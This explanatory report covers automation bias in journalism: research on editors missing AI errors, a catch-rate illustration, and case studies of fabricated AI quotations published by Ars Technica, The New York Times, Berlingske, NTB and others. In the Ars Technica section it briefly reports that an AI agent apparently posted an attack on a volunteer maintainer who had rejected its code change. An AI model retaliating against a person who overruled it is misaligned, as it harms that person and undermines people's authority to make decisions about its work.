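Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for mistakes. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a paper on scientific writing, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person accepts something false the AI produced, such as a wrong date. In an error of omission, the person fails to notice a problem because the AI missed it too.

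The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Correcting AI-written text also takes extra effort, since an editor can approve a false sentence by doing nothing but has to find the right fact to replace it.

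An experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group suggests how large the effect could be. On a difficult task, those who used ChatGPT were about 20 per cent less likely to make the correct recommendation, because its convincing but wrong analysis misled many of them. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) cites that result and adds a study in a newsroom.

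One study followed five journalism students for 14 weeks as they turned news articles into short videos, usually with a script drafted by GPT-4. A faculty member acted as editor and recorded the problems in the first version of each of the 26 videos. She attributed 11 of the 15 major problems and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI. The students had performed these scripts on camera, including lines such as "a little bird told me", so they had done more than skim them. When she asked why they had kept such phrases, the typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists who tried the AI tool also accepted poor suggestions.

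The students used the AI tool for 20 of the 26 videos, or 77 per cent, and it accounted for 76 per cent of all the problems, so the study does not show that AI scripts were more prone to problems than human ones. Most of the problems concerned tone and clarity rather than facts. The study does show that people with journalistic training will read an AI's bad sentence aloud without objecting to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the students deferred to the tool because making videos was new to them. A reporter editing copy on an unfamiliar subject may defer to it for the same reason. Every student's first video needed a complete reshoot, but the students improved with practice and criticism, and some later videos needed no changes.

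### Attention when errors are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of what they're searching for when it is rare. Baggage screening is the usual example, and an editor checking text from a good AI tool has a similar job. At the error rates in the NewsBench test, an editor would check nearly 120 claims from GPT-5.5 for every false one, compared with about 23 from Claude Opus 4.7. The more accurate tool is the better one to use, but an editor has less reason to stay alert when checking its text.

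In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants judged whether news texts came from a person or from one of six language models. They could not tell the difference, and their judgement declined after only about 30 items. This is only indirect evidence about editors, because guessing who wrote a text is a different task from finding a false claim in it, and the experiment did not vary how rare the AI texts were.

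### Fluent prose

AI prose is usually smooth whether or not the facts are right, so an editor gets few of the usual hints that a writer was unsure. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58 per cent of the users who had encountered hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign. But the survey could only count hallucinations that people had noticed, and they are less likely to notice a false claim in a well-written paragraph, so the figure does not show that most hallucinations are badly written.

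A reader who misses a false statement may not even feel uneasy about it. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-generated text, some of it hallucinated. The response to hallucinated words differed from the response to accurate ones only when the reader correctly recognised the error. The paper's explanation is that fluent, plausible text weakens the mental process that normally detects a conflict. This was a small laboratory study, and the participants were not checking copy for publication.

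AI products also seldom answer that they don't know something. In the EBU project, they declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that this had not happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Most editors would catch that error because the story had been in the news for months, but they would be less likely to catch an error stated just as confidently about a planning dispute in a town they had never visited.

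Lost attributions are even harder to notice. Hagar and colleagues argue that such errors sound plausible and fit the story the reader expects, unlike a wrong name or date. The sentence may even be true, but if a draft states as fact what only one side in a lawsuit alleges, the newspaper is endorsing that side's claim.

### Missing notes

An AI draft may be based only on material that someone pasted into the software, without any reporter's notes. *Developing Story* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined that material at two small outlets, one in southern California and one covering a small Mediterranean country. The study matched output from a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations to 111 published articles. At least 104 of the 182 pieces of source material came from outside the outlet, including 34 press releases and 33 articles by other news organisations. An editor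 who compared a draft with a press release would confirm only that the software had copied the company's version correctly.

Without notes, people tend to check what looks wrong. Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed a student intern at the Norwegian broadcaster TV2 who had made its 2025 election quiz, which asks readers about political issues and tells them which parties they agree with. Readers completed the quiz 918,000 times. The intern used AI tools to find the parties' positions in their programmes and to draft summaries, which she then reworded. She asked follow-up questions when something looked wrong, but not consistently when it looked right. Four or five errors ended up in the quiz.

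Some information is lost during research, before there is a draft to check. Yu and colleagues point out that journalists set up AI research tools to suit themselves, often outside their employer's oversight, and that these tools influence which sources they find. An editor who approves the finished article cannot see a source the tool never returned.

### Time pressure and the cost of checking

Newsrooms usually adopt AI to save time, but checking its output fully uses up some of the time saved. In Columbia Journalism Review's test, people needed three to four hours for each meeting summary, while the AI tools took about a minute. To find what a summary has left out, an editor has to know what happened at the meeting, and learning that takes a good part of the three or four hours.

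For the 2025 election, the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK added more parties and questions to its own quiz because it expected AI to speed up the work. The journalist in charge found that the tool made errors, some of them serious, and that correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. He stopped using it and was left with what he called "an insane amount of work". He was the most experienced of the quiz makers Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed, and he used AI the least.

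The managers responsible for AI at all four organisations in the same study, however, said it had made journalists more efficient, and the reporter who made *Dagbladet*'s quiz agreed. Their tasks may have suited the software better, or an experienced journalist may find more to correct, but the study interviewed only nine people, too few to tell which. The managers at *Dagbladet* and *VG* thought their organisations needed to become more tolerant of AI errors, whereas TV2's said that two or three in every story would be unacceptable.

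When nobody insists on a thorough check, drafts can go out almost as the software wrote them. Brigham and colleagues compared AI drafts with the published articles and found that a median of 62 per cent of the draft survived, counting words that appeared in both texts in the same order. One outlet published most of its articles on the day of the AI conversation, and the other published most of them the day after. The overlap measures rewriting rather than checking, since an accurate draft needs few changes however carefully someone reads it. Still, the schedule left little time to contact anyone for confirmation. The conversations date from the first years of ChatGPT, and the two outlets may not have been typical even then.

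### The catch rate

The number of flawed articles an outlet publishes depends on how many AI drafts it produces and what share of the flawed ones its editors catch. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 drafts contain an error and editors catch 80 per cent of those. They fix 32 and miss 8. If the outlet uses the time saved to double its output, and the editors remain just as careful, 80 of 200 drafts contain an error and 16 flawed articles are published.

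Suppose also that the outlet used to publish 5 flawed articles per 100 when its staff wrote everything. To match that rate, the editors have to catch 35 of the 40 flawed drafts, or 87.5 per cent. The table gives two more cases.

| Drafts | Drafts with an error | Catch rate | Flawed articles published | Flawed articles per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| 200 | 80 | 80% | 16 | 8 |
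| 100 | 40 | 87.5% | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 80 | 90% | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 20 | 60% | 8 | 8 |

The fourth row shows an outlet that doubles its output without increasing its total number of flawed articles. Its editors must catch 90 per cent of flawed drafts, with twice as many drafts to read. In the last row, a better tool has halved the number of flawed drafts, but the editors have relaxed and now catch only 60 per cent of them, so readers see as many errors as they did with the worse tool.

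An outlet can estimate how many drafts contain errors by checking a sample thoroughly. It is harder to measure what share of errors editors catch, because there is no record of the ones everyone missed. The outlet could estimate that share by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the editors find before publication.

### Checking against original sources

The most dependable way to catch errors is to compare each claim with its original source, because this also catches errors that look correct. *The New York Times* required this check for a tool that searches the released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to *Epstein Files Engine* (2026), the newspaper told reporters to verify the tool's findings against the documents it cited, add their own reporting, and not trust its statistical claims. More than 100 journalists asked the tool 4,500 questions between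 February and mid-June 2026, and at least 20 of its written reports contributed to published articles. Reporters will therefore use such a tool under strict conditions, but the figures don't measure how many errors those conditions prevented.

A checklist can direct an editor's attention to errors they would otherwise miss. Hagar and colleagues propose asking whether the document makes the argument or only mentions the subject, who exactly made the claim, and whether the text supports the AI's description of the source. They based these questions on the errors they found and did not test whether asking them helps editors catch more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the general idea some support by listing slow, deliberate thinking as a possible remedy for automation bias.

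### Links from claims to sources

Links make checking faster, which is why TV2's intern preferred NotebookLM. NotebookLM's lower error rate in the TikTok test suggests that links may also reduce errors, although the three tools differed in other ways. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested small models that a newsroom can run on its own computers and found that the great majority of claims matched the documents they cited.

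An editor who sees a link may assume that it supports the sentence. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back up medical claims with exact quotations. Genuine quotations fully supported the claim in only 62 per cent of cases for GPT-5.4 mini and 79 per cent for GPT-5 mini. By a more lenient standard, both models scored above 99 per cent. The quotations were nearly always relevant but often did not prove the whole claim, and a hurried reader can easily miss the difference. GPT-5.4 mini did much better with claims of under 25 words (77 per cent) than with those of 35 or more (52 per cent), so an editor might check the long sentences first.

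Citing reputable sources doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Claude Opus 4.7 cited better sources on average than the other three models in the NewsBench test, but 41 per cent of its answers contained a false claim.

### A second reader

A colleague can catch a problem that the first reader does not know enough to question. One of the AI-generated questions in TV2's quiz contained the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. The intern did not recognise the phrase as partisan, but an economics journalist did when the intern sent the quiz round for comments, and it was removed. In the student newsroom, too, the editor caught the problems that the students had filmed.

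In the invented example, a second reader who caught 80 per cent of the remaining errors would cut the number of flawed articles from 8 to fewer than 2. Real second readers will probably do worse, because a sentence plausible enough to get past one person may well get past another. *Dagbladet*'s quiz maker did not know whether the colleagues who checked his work had used AI. If they had used the same tool as he did, it could have repeated its mistake.

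Even experts disagree about what counts as an error. When Wilde and colleagues had fact-checking specialists independently judge the same claims, the specialists' agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be, for instance about the words "most states" in a claim about the United Nations. A second reader will therefore raise some objections that the first would reject, so someone needs the authority to decide.

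The method also depends on the newsroom still employing people like the economics journalist. Reisjå and Løvlie worry that it may not, because journalists who leave routine work to AI lose practice in the skills they need to supervise it. They predict this but did not measure it. The Dutch journalists whom Dodds and colleagues interviewed were more confident of staying in control. But TV2 had already given the quiz to an intern, partly because its experienced political reporters were busy.

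### Automated checks

The simplest and most reliable automated check is to search an interview transcript for each quotation in a draft and flag any that do not match. The study of parent-teacher interviews used this method to score its models. It would have caught the altered quotation about the Birmingham strike, but it would not catch genuine words attributed to the wrong person, as when ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by one of his ministers.

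Attributed statements are harder for AI models to find when they are not in quotation marks. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits*, ChatGPT correctly identified 230 of the 251 quotes that a researcher had marked in 20 articles. Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* tested 13 models on the broader task of listing all the sourced statements in news stories. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced, reached 80 per cent accuracy.

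AI can also check whether claims are true, with mixed results. The automated judge in the NewsBench test scored 0.69 out of 1 for agreement with the human verdicts, and was better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones. But when a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the human experts had called true, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity in 60 per cent of them. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. An automated check like this could be a good supplement to a human one, as long as an editor has time to check the false alarms.

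NRK did not have that time because it wanted software to fact-check politicians during live debates. A debate might contain 300 claims, of which perhaps three were worth checking, and the software could not identify them. The *Dagbladet* quiz maker had a more practical method, which was to put his questions to two AI systems and look up the facts where their answers differed. This saves work, but it misses any error that both systems make.

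### Responsibility without control

News organisations commonly answer doubts about AI by saying that a journalist remains responsible for the result. Yu and colleagues object that a journalist can be formally responsible without having control, which requires being able to inspect and influence the decisions that matter. A journalist who has ten minutes for a draft, and no say in which tool the company bought, can do little of either. If an error is published, the company can point to its rule and the journalist takes the blame.

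TV2's intern told Reisjå and Løvlie that the errors in the quiz were "on me" because she had not checked things properly. She had training in assessing AI output, but she had never made such a quiz before and would have preferred to do the work by hand if there had been time. Her managers' decisions had created those conditions.

Personal responsibility can still help. The strength of automation bias seems to depend partly on accountability, according to the International AI Safety Report, and a journalist who expects to answer for an error has a reason to look for it. But for the rule to be fair and effective, the person who signs off a draft needs enough time to trace its claims and the authority to hold it back, even if the outlet then publishes fewer articles than planned.

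## How did errors get through at outlets that had rules?

In 2025 and 2026, AI errors reached readers at several newsrooms whose rules, if followed, should have stopped them. Tobitt keeps a running list of such incidents for Press Gazette, a British trade site. Some reporters used AI for research and copied false quotations from it. Elsewhere, staff used the wrong tool or skipped a required check. In other cases, editors too readily trusted finished text from freelancers, syndicates and impostors.

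### False quotations from research aids

On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular Python charting library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what he took to be an AI agent, and the agent had apparently responded by posting an attack on him. The article quoted his blog about the incident, but he had written none of the quoted sentences. In one plausible-sounding quote, reproduced in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, he supposedly predicted that "the boundary between human intent and machine output" would become harder to trace.

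In a statement reprinted by Aftermath, Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, explains that he wanted to add material from a new blog post to the previous day's draft. He tried to extract verbatim passages for his outline with an experimental tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code. When the tool returned a refusal, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase instead of the exact words. He was ill with a fever and rushing to finish, and he never compared the quotations in his outline with the post, which was only a couple of pages long.

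Ars already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material, except labelled examples of what AI produces. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, wrote that the article had broken this rule, but did not name either author. Edwards took full responsibility and said that people had written the text, which seems true except for the quotations. The rule applied to what Ars published, but Edwards mistook a chatbot's words for Shambaugh's. His co-author, Kyle Orland, did not catch the error because he had trusted Edwards to supply accurate quotations.

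Ars withdrew the article the same day. Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. Fisher said a review of recent work had found no other problems.

In April 2026 Ars Technica adopted new guidelines that restrict how reporters use AI tools as well as what they publish. Anything a reporter attributes to a named source must come from the reporter's own review of interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents. AI tools may not "generate, extract, or summarise" such material, whether for a quotation, a paraphrase or a description of someone's views.

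This ban is much stricter than a duty to verify, because it rules out even accurate extraction. A reporter can presumably still ask a tool which part of a long transcript deals with a subject and then copy the words from the transcript, though a strict editor might count that as extraction too. The ban sensibly covers paraphrases, which software that matches quotations against a transcript cannot check. Reporters lose a convenience, but a reporter working from bed with a fever is more likely to remember a flat ban than an instruction to be careful.

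*The New York Times* made a similar mistake two months later. On 14 April its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, attributed a quotation to the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, after an AI tool summarised his views and presented the summary as his words. She quoted him as saying in a March speech that "turncoats", members of parliament who had left his party for the governing Liberals, should resign that night and stand in by-elections.

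The *Times* later replaced the false quotation with a passage from a speech Poilievre gave in April, in which he said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. The false quotation had him demanding immediate resignations, which misrepresented his position as well as his tone.

A reader named Iris questioned the quotation on Bluesky the day after publication, according to The Walrus' *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026). She had looked for it in Poilievre's March speeches and could not find it. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, sixteen days after her post. By then the quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7.

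In their note, reproduced in Willison (2026), the editors blame the reporter for not checking what the tool returned and mention no change in the paper's rules. During the same months, other *Times* journalists were searching the Epstein files with an AI tool under explicit orders to verify its findings against the documents. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* asks whether the paper could afford an editor to double-check quotations. It probably could, but daily newspapers have traditionally left that job to the reporter.

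The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* bans AI from "direct article production" but lets journalists use it for research and summaries where appropriate. In a May 2026 case, the errors came from a permitted use. An AI tool was supposed to summarise what experts had said in an earlier *Berlingske* article, but it never received the article and made up the results. *Berlingske* removed a seven-paragraph section, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. The editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said the journalist had broken the rules that AI may not write articles and that journalists must work through whatever it produces.

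The journalist could have discovered the invention by comparing the summary with the old article, which *Berlingske* itself had published.

Peter Vandermeersch made the same kind of mistake in a personal newsletter, not in newsroom work, even though he knew the risk unusually well. He had edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* for nine years and then run the Irish business of its owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became a fellow at Mediahuis, where his work included "exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms", according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). For his newsletter on journalism, he summarised long reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool, and wrote from the summaries.

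*NRC* journalist Menno van den Bos found quotations he could not verify in 15 of the 53 posts in Vandermeersch's newsletter. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements. Vandermeersch wrote in *I am admitting my mistake* that he should have presented the words as paraphrases.

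That explanation does not fit every post. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people he misquoted describes his write-up of a special issue on the future of journalism. He attributed quotations to eight commentators, but none of them appeared in the issue, so it contained nothing of theirs for him to paraphrase. She searched for anything she might have said about "immersive knowledge", the subject of her supposed quotation, and found nothing.

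Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from the fellowship. Its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, said the group had strict rules requiring diligence, human oversight and transparency, according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. Vandermeersch had himself regularly recommended human oversight and warned colleagues about the irresistible quotations that language models produce. He realised late in 2025 that two of his posts contained false quotations, but did not correct them. Ars Technica and the *Times* published the same kind of error even though they have editors, so his working without one does not fully explain his errors.

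### Skipped checks and unapproved tools

Some newsrooms try to reduce hallucinations by building AI tools that draw only on reliable material. *Politiken*, another Danish newspaper, has a tool that writes fact boxes from the paper's archive, and the paper requires a person to check and approve them. In May 2025 it ran a feature about an author with a fact box that made false claims about the prizes he had won and the books he had published.

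Amalie Kestler, the editor-in-chief of *Politiken*, told a Danish trade magazine that someone had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, and that nobody had fact-checked the result. But in its published correction, *Politiken* linked the errors to the testing of new tools based on its archive, while admitting that the human check was not done properly. If Kestler is right, the archive tool was not at fault, and staff had bypassed both safeguards. *Politiken* told its staff that it was reviewing its AI guidelines.

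NTB, the Norwegian news agency, also lets its journalists use AI, provided they use its in-house tools, one of which helps with quotations. Early on 15 October 2025, it sent out a report on the annual security review of the telecoms company Telenor. Journalisten's *NTB withdrew a lawsuit with false quotes and a false source* (2025) ("lawsuit" mistranslates the Norwegian for a news story) compared the report with the review and found that all five direct quotations were false. One falsely had Telenor calling for a national standard requiring at least 24 hours of backup power. Another was attributed to a foreword that NTB's report said was signed by the company's security director, Håkon Berg. Telenor has never had a security director of that name, and its chief executive had signed the foreword.

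NTB's news editor, Christina Dorthellinger Nygaard, confirmed that the errors came from AI and that the journalist had not used the in-house tools. Telenor complained quickly, and NTB withdrew the report the same morning, but a news agency cannot delete its customers' copies. The website Nettavisen replaced the story after an hour and a half, while the business newspaper *Finansavisen* still had it online two weeks later. NTB reviewed other reports, found no further cases, and put its use of AI for quotations on the agenda of an editorial meeting.

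A rule about approved tools is easy to break, because anyone can open a public chatbot in a browser. It also protects against errors less well than checking the text against its source. If someone at NTB had searched Telenor's review for the five quotations, the report would have failed that check, whichever tool had produced it.

Other outlets had banned AI-written articles. In January 2025, the Dutch edition of *Harper's Bazaar* published a list of the five best Dutch books of 2024. Thomas Heerma van Voss, who had written one of them, noticed that the magazine had described its plot incorrectly. He asked ChatGPT what his book was about and got a similar answer. The magazine corrected and republished the list without telling him whether AI had written it. Its publisher, whose guidelines did not allow AI to write articles, did not admit that AI had written the list until the news organisation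 NOS asked.

Indicator's *35 notable AI fails from 2025* includes a front-page story about car sales that Pakistan's biggest English-language newspaper published with part of a chatbot's reply to the reporter still in it. The newspaper said that using AI to write the story had violated its policy. A leftover reply usually doesn't affect a story's facts, but it suggests that nobody read the final text carefully, so an editor would probably have missed a wrong sales figure too.

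### The summer reading list

A newsroom's AI rules may have little effect on text it buys from others. On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published "Heat Index", a 64-page summer guide. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that readers found invented books in its reading list. The 15 titles included real ones, such as Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*, according to PEN America's *AI Generated Fake Book Reflects Danger to Journalism*. They also included *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee, who announced two days later that she had not written such a novel and would not write one. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had published the same list a few days before the *Sun-Times*.

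Marco Buscaglia had produced the list with AI while freelancing for King Features, a Hearst company that supplies newspapers with ready-made material. King Features said that its strict policy against using AI to create content covered freelancers, and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI. The *Inquirer*'s editor said the list also violated the newspaper's own policies.

The *Sun-Times* inserted the whole section without review by its editorial staff and did not tell readers that another company produced it. The newspapers apparently relied on King Features to check the list, and King Features relied on Buscaglia. Any of them could have found the problem by searching for a few of the titles.

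King Features dismissed Buscaglia within days (Bauder, 2025, *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*). The *Sun-Times* removed the section from its electronic edition and changed its policy to require licensed material to meet its editorial standards and carry a clear statement of who made it. The *Inquirer* said it was looking for better ways to vet such supplements.

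### Freelancers and impostors

The *New York Times* book review with passages from *The Guardian* was also by a freelancer, Alex Preston. It appeared on 6 January 2026, and the *Times* learned of the problem only when a reader contacted it in late March, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. The editors added a note on 30 March, twelve weeks after publication.

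Preston had been asked for 1,000 words. According to UnHerd, he told *The Spectator*'s literary editor that his draft was too short and that he was in a rush. If he wanted the tool to make up the missing length, that would help to explain what happened, because a model can lengthen a review only by adding material that doesn't come from the reviewer's own reading of the book. An editor checking the added passages for accuracy might have found nothing wrong, since a professional critic had written the originals. This error called for a plagiarism check, which is a separate procedure. The *Times* said it had found no problems in Preston's earlier reviews.

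*Wired* had banned AI-written text since 2023, but on 7 May 2025 it published a feature by a writer calling herself Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry in online spaces such as *Minecraft*. Talking Biz News' *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* quotes the magazine as saying that the editing "raised no alarms" and that the writer answered notes promptly and amiably. The editors became suspicious only when she could not supply the details needed for *Wired*'s payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. They ran the story through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a person.

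*Wired* looked more closely at the details, concluded that the story was an AI fabrication, and removed it. A ban on AI text depends on contributors' honesty unless editors can detect a breach, and the detectors didn't help here. *Wired* had a better safeguard. It said that stories by first-time contributors should generally get a proper fact-check and an edit by someone more senior, and that this one had received neither. A fact-checker who tried to reach the couples would probably have discovered the fraud.

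Press Gazette exposed Blanchard's other work in August, after Jacob Furedi, an editor at the magazine *Dispatch*, sent it a suspicious pitch. Business Insider had published two of her essays. It searched its archive more widely, removed 38 essays in total because it doubted the writers' identity or truthfulness, and tightened its checks on contributors.

Editing can even help an impostor avoid detection. In September 2026 *Science* magazine removed an article it had published three months earlier under the name of Caroline Williams, a real British science journalist who had nothing to do with it. The author had apparently used AI, and two of the quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. Williams saw the first draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written", but several rounds of editing made it publishable and removed a reason for suspicion. The editors never spoke to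 the author. Their managing news editor said they would now need to use phone and video calls, though he doubted that this would be a perfect system.

Some editors trusted a contributor because other editors had. The Canadian magazine *Policy Options* accepted an article from a "Daniel Robson", who was probably invented, partly because other Canadian outlets had already published him. Its editor-in-chief, Les Perreaux, called this a "trust cascade", in which publication becomes a credential. The *Ottawa Citizen*, which had run three of Robson's opinion pieces, now requires new opinion writers to meet one of its journalists in person and pose for a photograph. Because this checks identity rather than facts, it would have stopped Robson but not Buscaglia or Preston, who were real people writing under their own names.

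### From permitted use to published error

Many of these errors began with uses of AI that newsroom policies commonly permit. *Berlingske* allows summaries, as does AP under its 2026 rules. Edwards wanted help with an outline, and Preston ran a draft he had written himself through an AI tool. Few of the cases involved asking a chatbot for a whole article, apart from the reading list, the *Harper's Bazaar* article and the work of the impostors.

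At Ars Technica, Edwards' notes did not distinguish a paraphrase by ChatGPT from a quotation he had copied himself. Once a sentence is in quotation marks in a reporter's notes, it looks like evidence. Editors who see it in the draft have no reason to suspect that software wrote it, so they will not think to apply a policy on AI-written text.

A newsroom can deal with this by requiring reporters to copy every quotation from the original recording, transcript or document, and to keep AI output in a separate file. Checking a quotation is usually quick. Iris had checked the Poilievre quotation by the day after publication, apparently on her own, and a reporter at Ars would have needed only a few minutes to check Shambaugh's blog. Checking takes longer when the source is a three-hour meeting, but a reporter who didn't attend the meeting or listen to the recording should not be quoting from it.

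### Who found the errors

The table lists the main cases. A dash means that the outlet or the published reports give no answer.

| Case | Rule in force | Who found the error | Time before correction or removal | What the organisation did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica, February 2026 | No AI-generated material except labelled demonstrations | The misquoted source and readers | Same day | Dismissed the reporter and banned AI for anything attributed to a named source |
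| *New York Times*, Poilievre quotation, April 2026 | Reporter should check AI output | A reader | 17 days | Corrected the article |
| *Berlingske*, May 2026 | AI for research and summaries only | – | – | Suspended the journalist |
| Vandermeersch's newsletter, 2025–26 | Mediahuis rules on diligence, oversight and transparency | A journalist working for *NRC* | Up to about five months | Suspended him |
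| *Politiken*, May 2025 | Human check and approval | – | – | Reviewed its guidelines |
| NTB, October 2025 | In-house AI tools only | Telenor | Same morning, but over two weeks on one customer's site | Reviewed other reports |
| *Harper's Bazaar*, Netherlands, January 2025 | No AI-written articles | An author on the list | – | Corrected and republished the article |
| Summer reading list, May 2025 | King Features and *Inquirer* policies against AI content | Readers | A few days | *Sun-Times* extended its standards to licensed material |
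| *New York Times*, book review, January 2026 | Ban on unattributed work and reliance on AI | A reader | 12 weeks | Dropped the reviewer |
| *Wired*, May 2025 | No AI text; fact-check for new contributors | *Wired*, after a payment problem | Soon after publication | Removed the article |
| *Science*, 2026 | – | The journalist whose name the author used | About three months | Planned calls with writers |

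In eight of the nine cases where the finder is known, someone outside the publication found the error. The exception is *Wired*, where the first warning came from the payment system, not from editing. Accounts of the Ars Technica case differ slightly. Harrison Dupré credits Shambaugh with pointing out the false quotations, while Aftermath says readers noticed them. Shambaugh and the readers may both have done so within hours.

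Corrections came fastest when the misquoted person or company complained. Telenor and Shambaugh knew at once that they had not said the words attributed to them, and both had reason to be looking for coverage that day. When an attentive reader had to notice the error, it could last for weeks. The *Times* was slow even after the reader reported the error, so an outlet that relies on the public to find its errors also needs someone to read the reports.

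Outsiders may dominate the table partly because of how such cases become known. If an editor finds a hallucination before publication, there is nothing to report, and if the editor finds it an hour later, the outlet can quietly correct it. False quotations are probably overrepresented for a similar reason. A misquoted person can deny the words, as seven of the people Vandermeersch misquoted did, but a wrong founding date leaves no one with a similar reason to complain. Maier found that even sources who knew a local news story was wrong seldom told the newspaper.

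### What the list leaves out

Tobitt's tracker contains failures that someone noticed, traced to AI and made public. It cannot show how many AI errors went unnoticed after publication, or how many the outlets' rules prevented, because an article that an editor stops before publication needs no correction.

Editors occasionally describe a problem they caught before publication. In June 2025 the Toronto magazine *The Grind* delayed its food issue after finding that a writer who had described the interiors of two local restaurants was not in Canada. The writer admitted that the people and places were "fictional composites". The editors then checked the other commissioned articles and found seven that they strongly suspected AI had written. Some of those writers had supplied false telephone numbers for the people they claimed to have interviewed. If the editors had not explained the delay, readers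 would have known only that the issue was late.

The number of exposed failures is therefore a poor way to compare newsrooms or rules. The public could have seen the same seven paragraphs removed whether *Berlingske*'s journalists had asked AI for 10,000 summaries in a year and caught every invented quotation except those in one article, or had asked for 50 and checked none.

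## How do newsrooms that let AI write drafts check them?

Some newsrooms routinely have AI write whole articles. They have dropped the rule limiting AI to assistive use, or never had one, and rely on human reviewers to catch its mistakes. Reviewers can catch more when they have a reliable source to check the draft against and fewer other drafts waiting.

### Cleveland.com's rewrite desk

*The Plain Dealer*, Cleveland's largest newspaper, publishes online as Cleveland.com. In January 2026 its editor, Chris Quinn, revived the rewrite desk, which at newspapers used to take telephone calls from reporters in the field and turn their notes into stories. Joshua Newman runs the new desk with an in-house version of ChatGPT that the paper's owner, Advance Local, provides.

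The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026) describes one newspaper's process. A reporter sends notes and quotes to Newman, who prompts the software to write an article. Newman reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter, who checks it again before publication. For the simplest stories, the software just rewrites a press release. Others begin with reporting, such as Hannah Drown's notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers in Lorain County, which became a 600-word article.

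Unlike at CNET, a reporter who gathered the facts is the last to see the draft and can spot invented remarks. Neither reviewer has that advantage when the story is a rewritten press release, because neither gathered the facts.

Quinn told the Post that he expects the reporters covering three suburban counties to file four stories a day each. In an eight-hour day, they would have at most two hours to report and write each story. If each county had one reporter, Newman would receive 12 drafts a day and have 40 minutes for each, including the prompting. But Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters write as many stories as before and have gained a day a week for reporting. She and Quinn may have been describing different reporters.

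The AI-drafted articles that the Post examined end with a note that they were "produced with assistance from AI tools and reviewed by Cleveland.com staff". A reporter who did the reporting gets the sole byline, while one who only forwarded a press release or a meeting transcript shares it with the "Advance Local Express Desk". The byline therefore reflects how much reporting a person did, not how much of the text AI wrote. Quinn compared AI to Microsoft Excel, which the paper also never disclosed using, but the comparison is poor because Excel doesn't write sentences. Poynter also found two AI-generated videos from the paper with no disclosure.

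Atassi acknowledged that the software hallucinates, most often in quotes, but said that none of these errors had been published. Quinn also reported no embarrassing mishaps. In a column quoted in The Lamp's *The Electronic Rewrite Man*, he promised readers: "We fact-check everything. Editors review it. Reporters get the final say." One staff member told the Post anonymously that the AI-generated stories had minimal guardrails. Quinn disputed this, saying that a reporter and an editor review every story.

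He confirmed that two people read each story, but not that they check each claim. The clean record is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because Maier found that people who spot mistakes in local news seldom report them.

### McClatchy's content scaling agent

McClatchy owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, including the *Miami Herald* and *The Sacramento Bee*. In early 2026 it began giving its newsrooms a "content scaling agent", built on Anthropic's Claude, that works from articles the company has already published.

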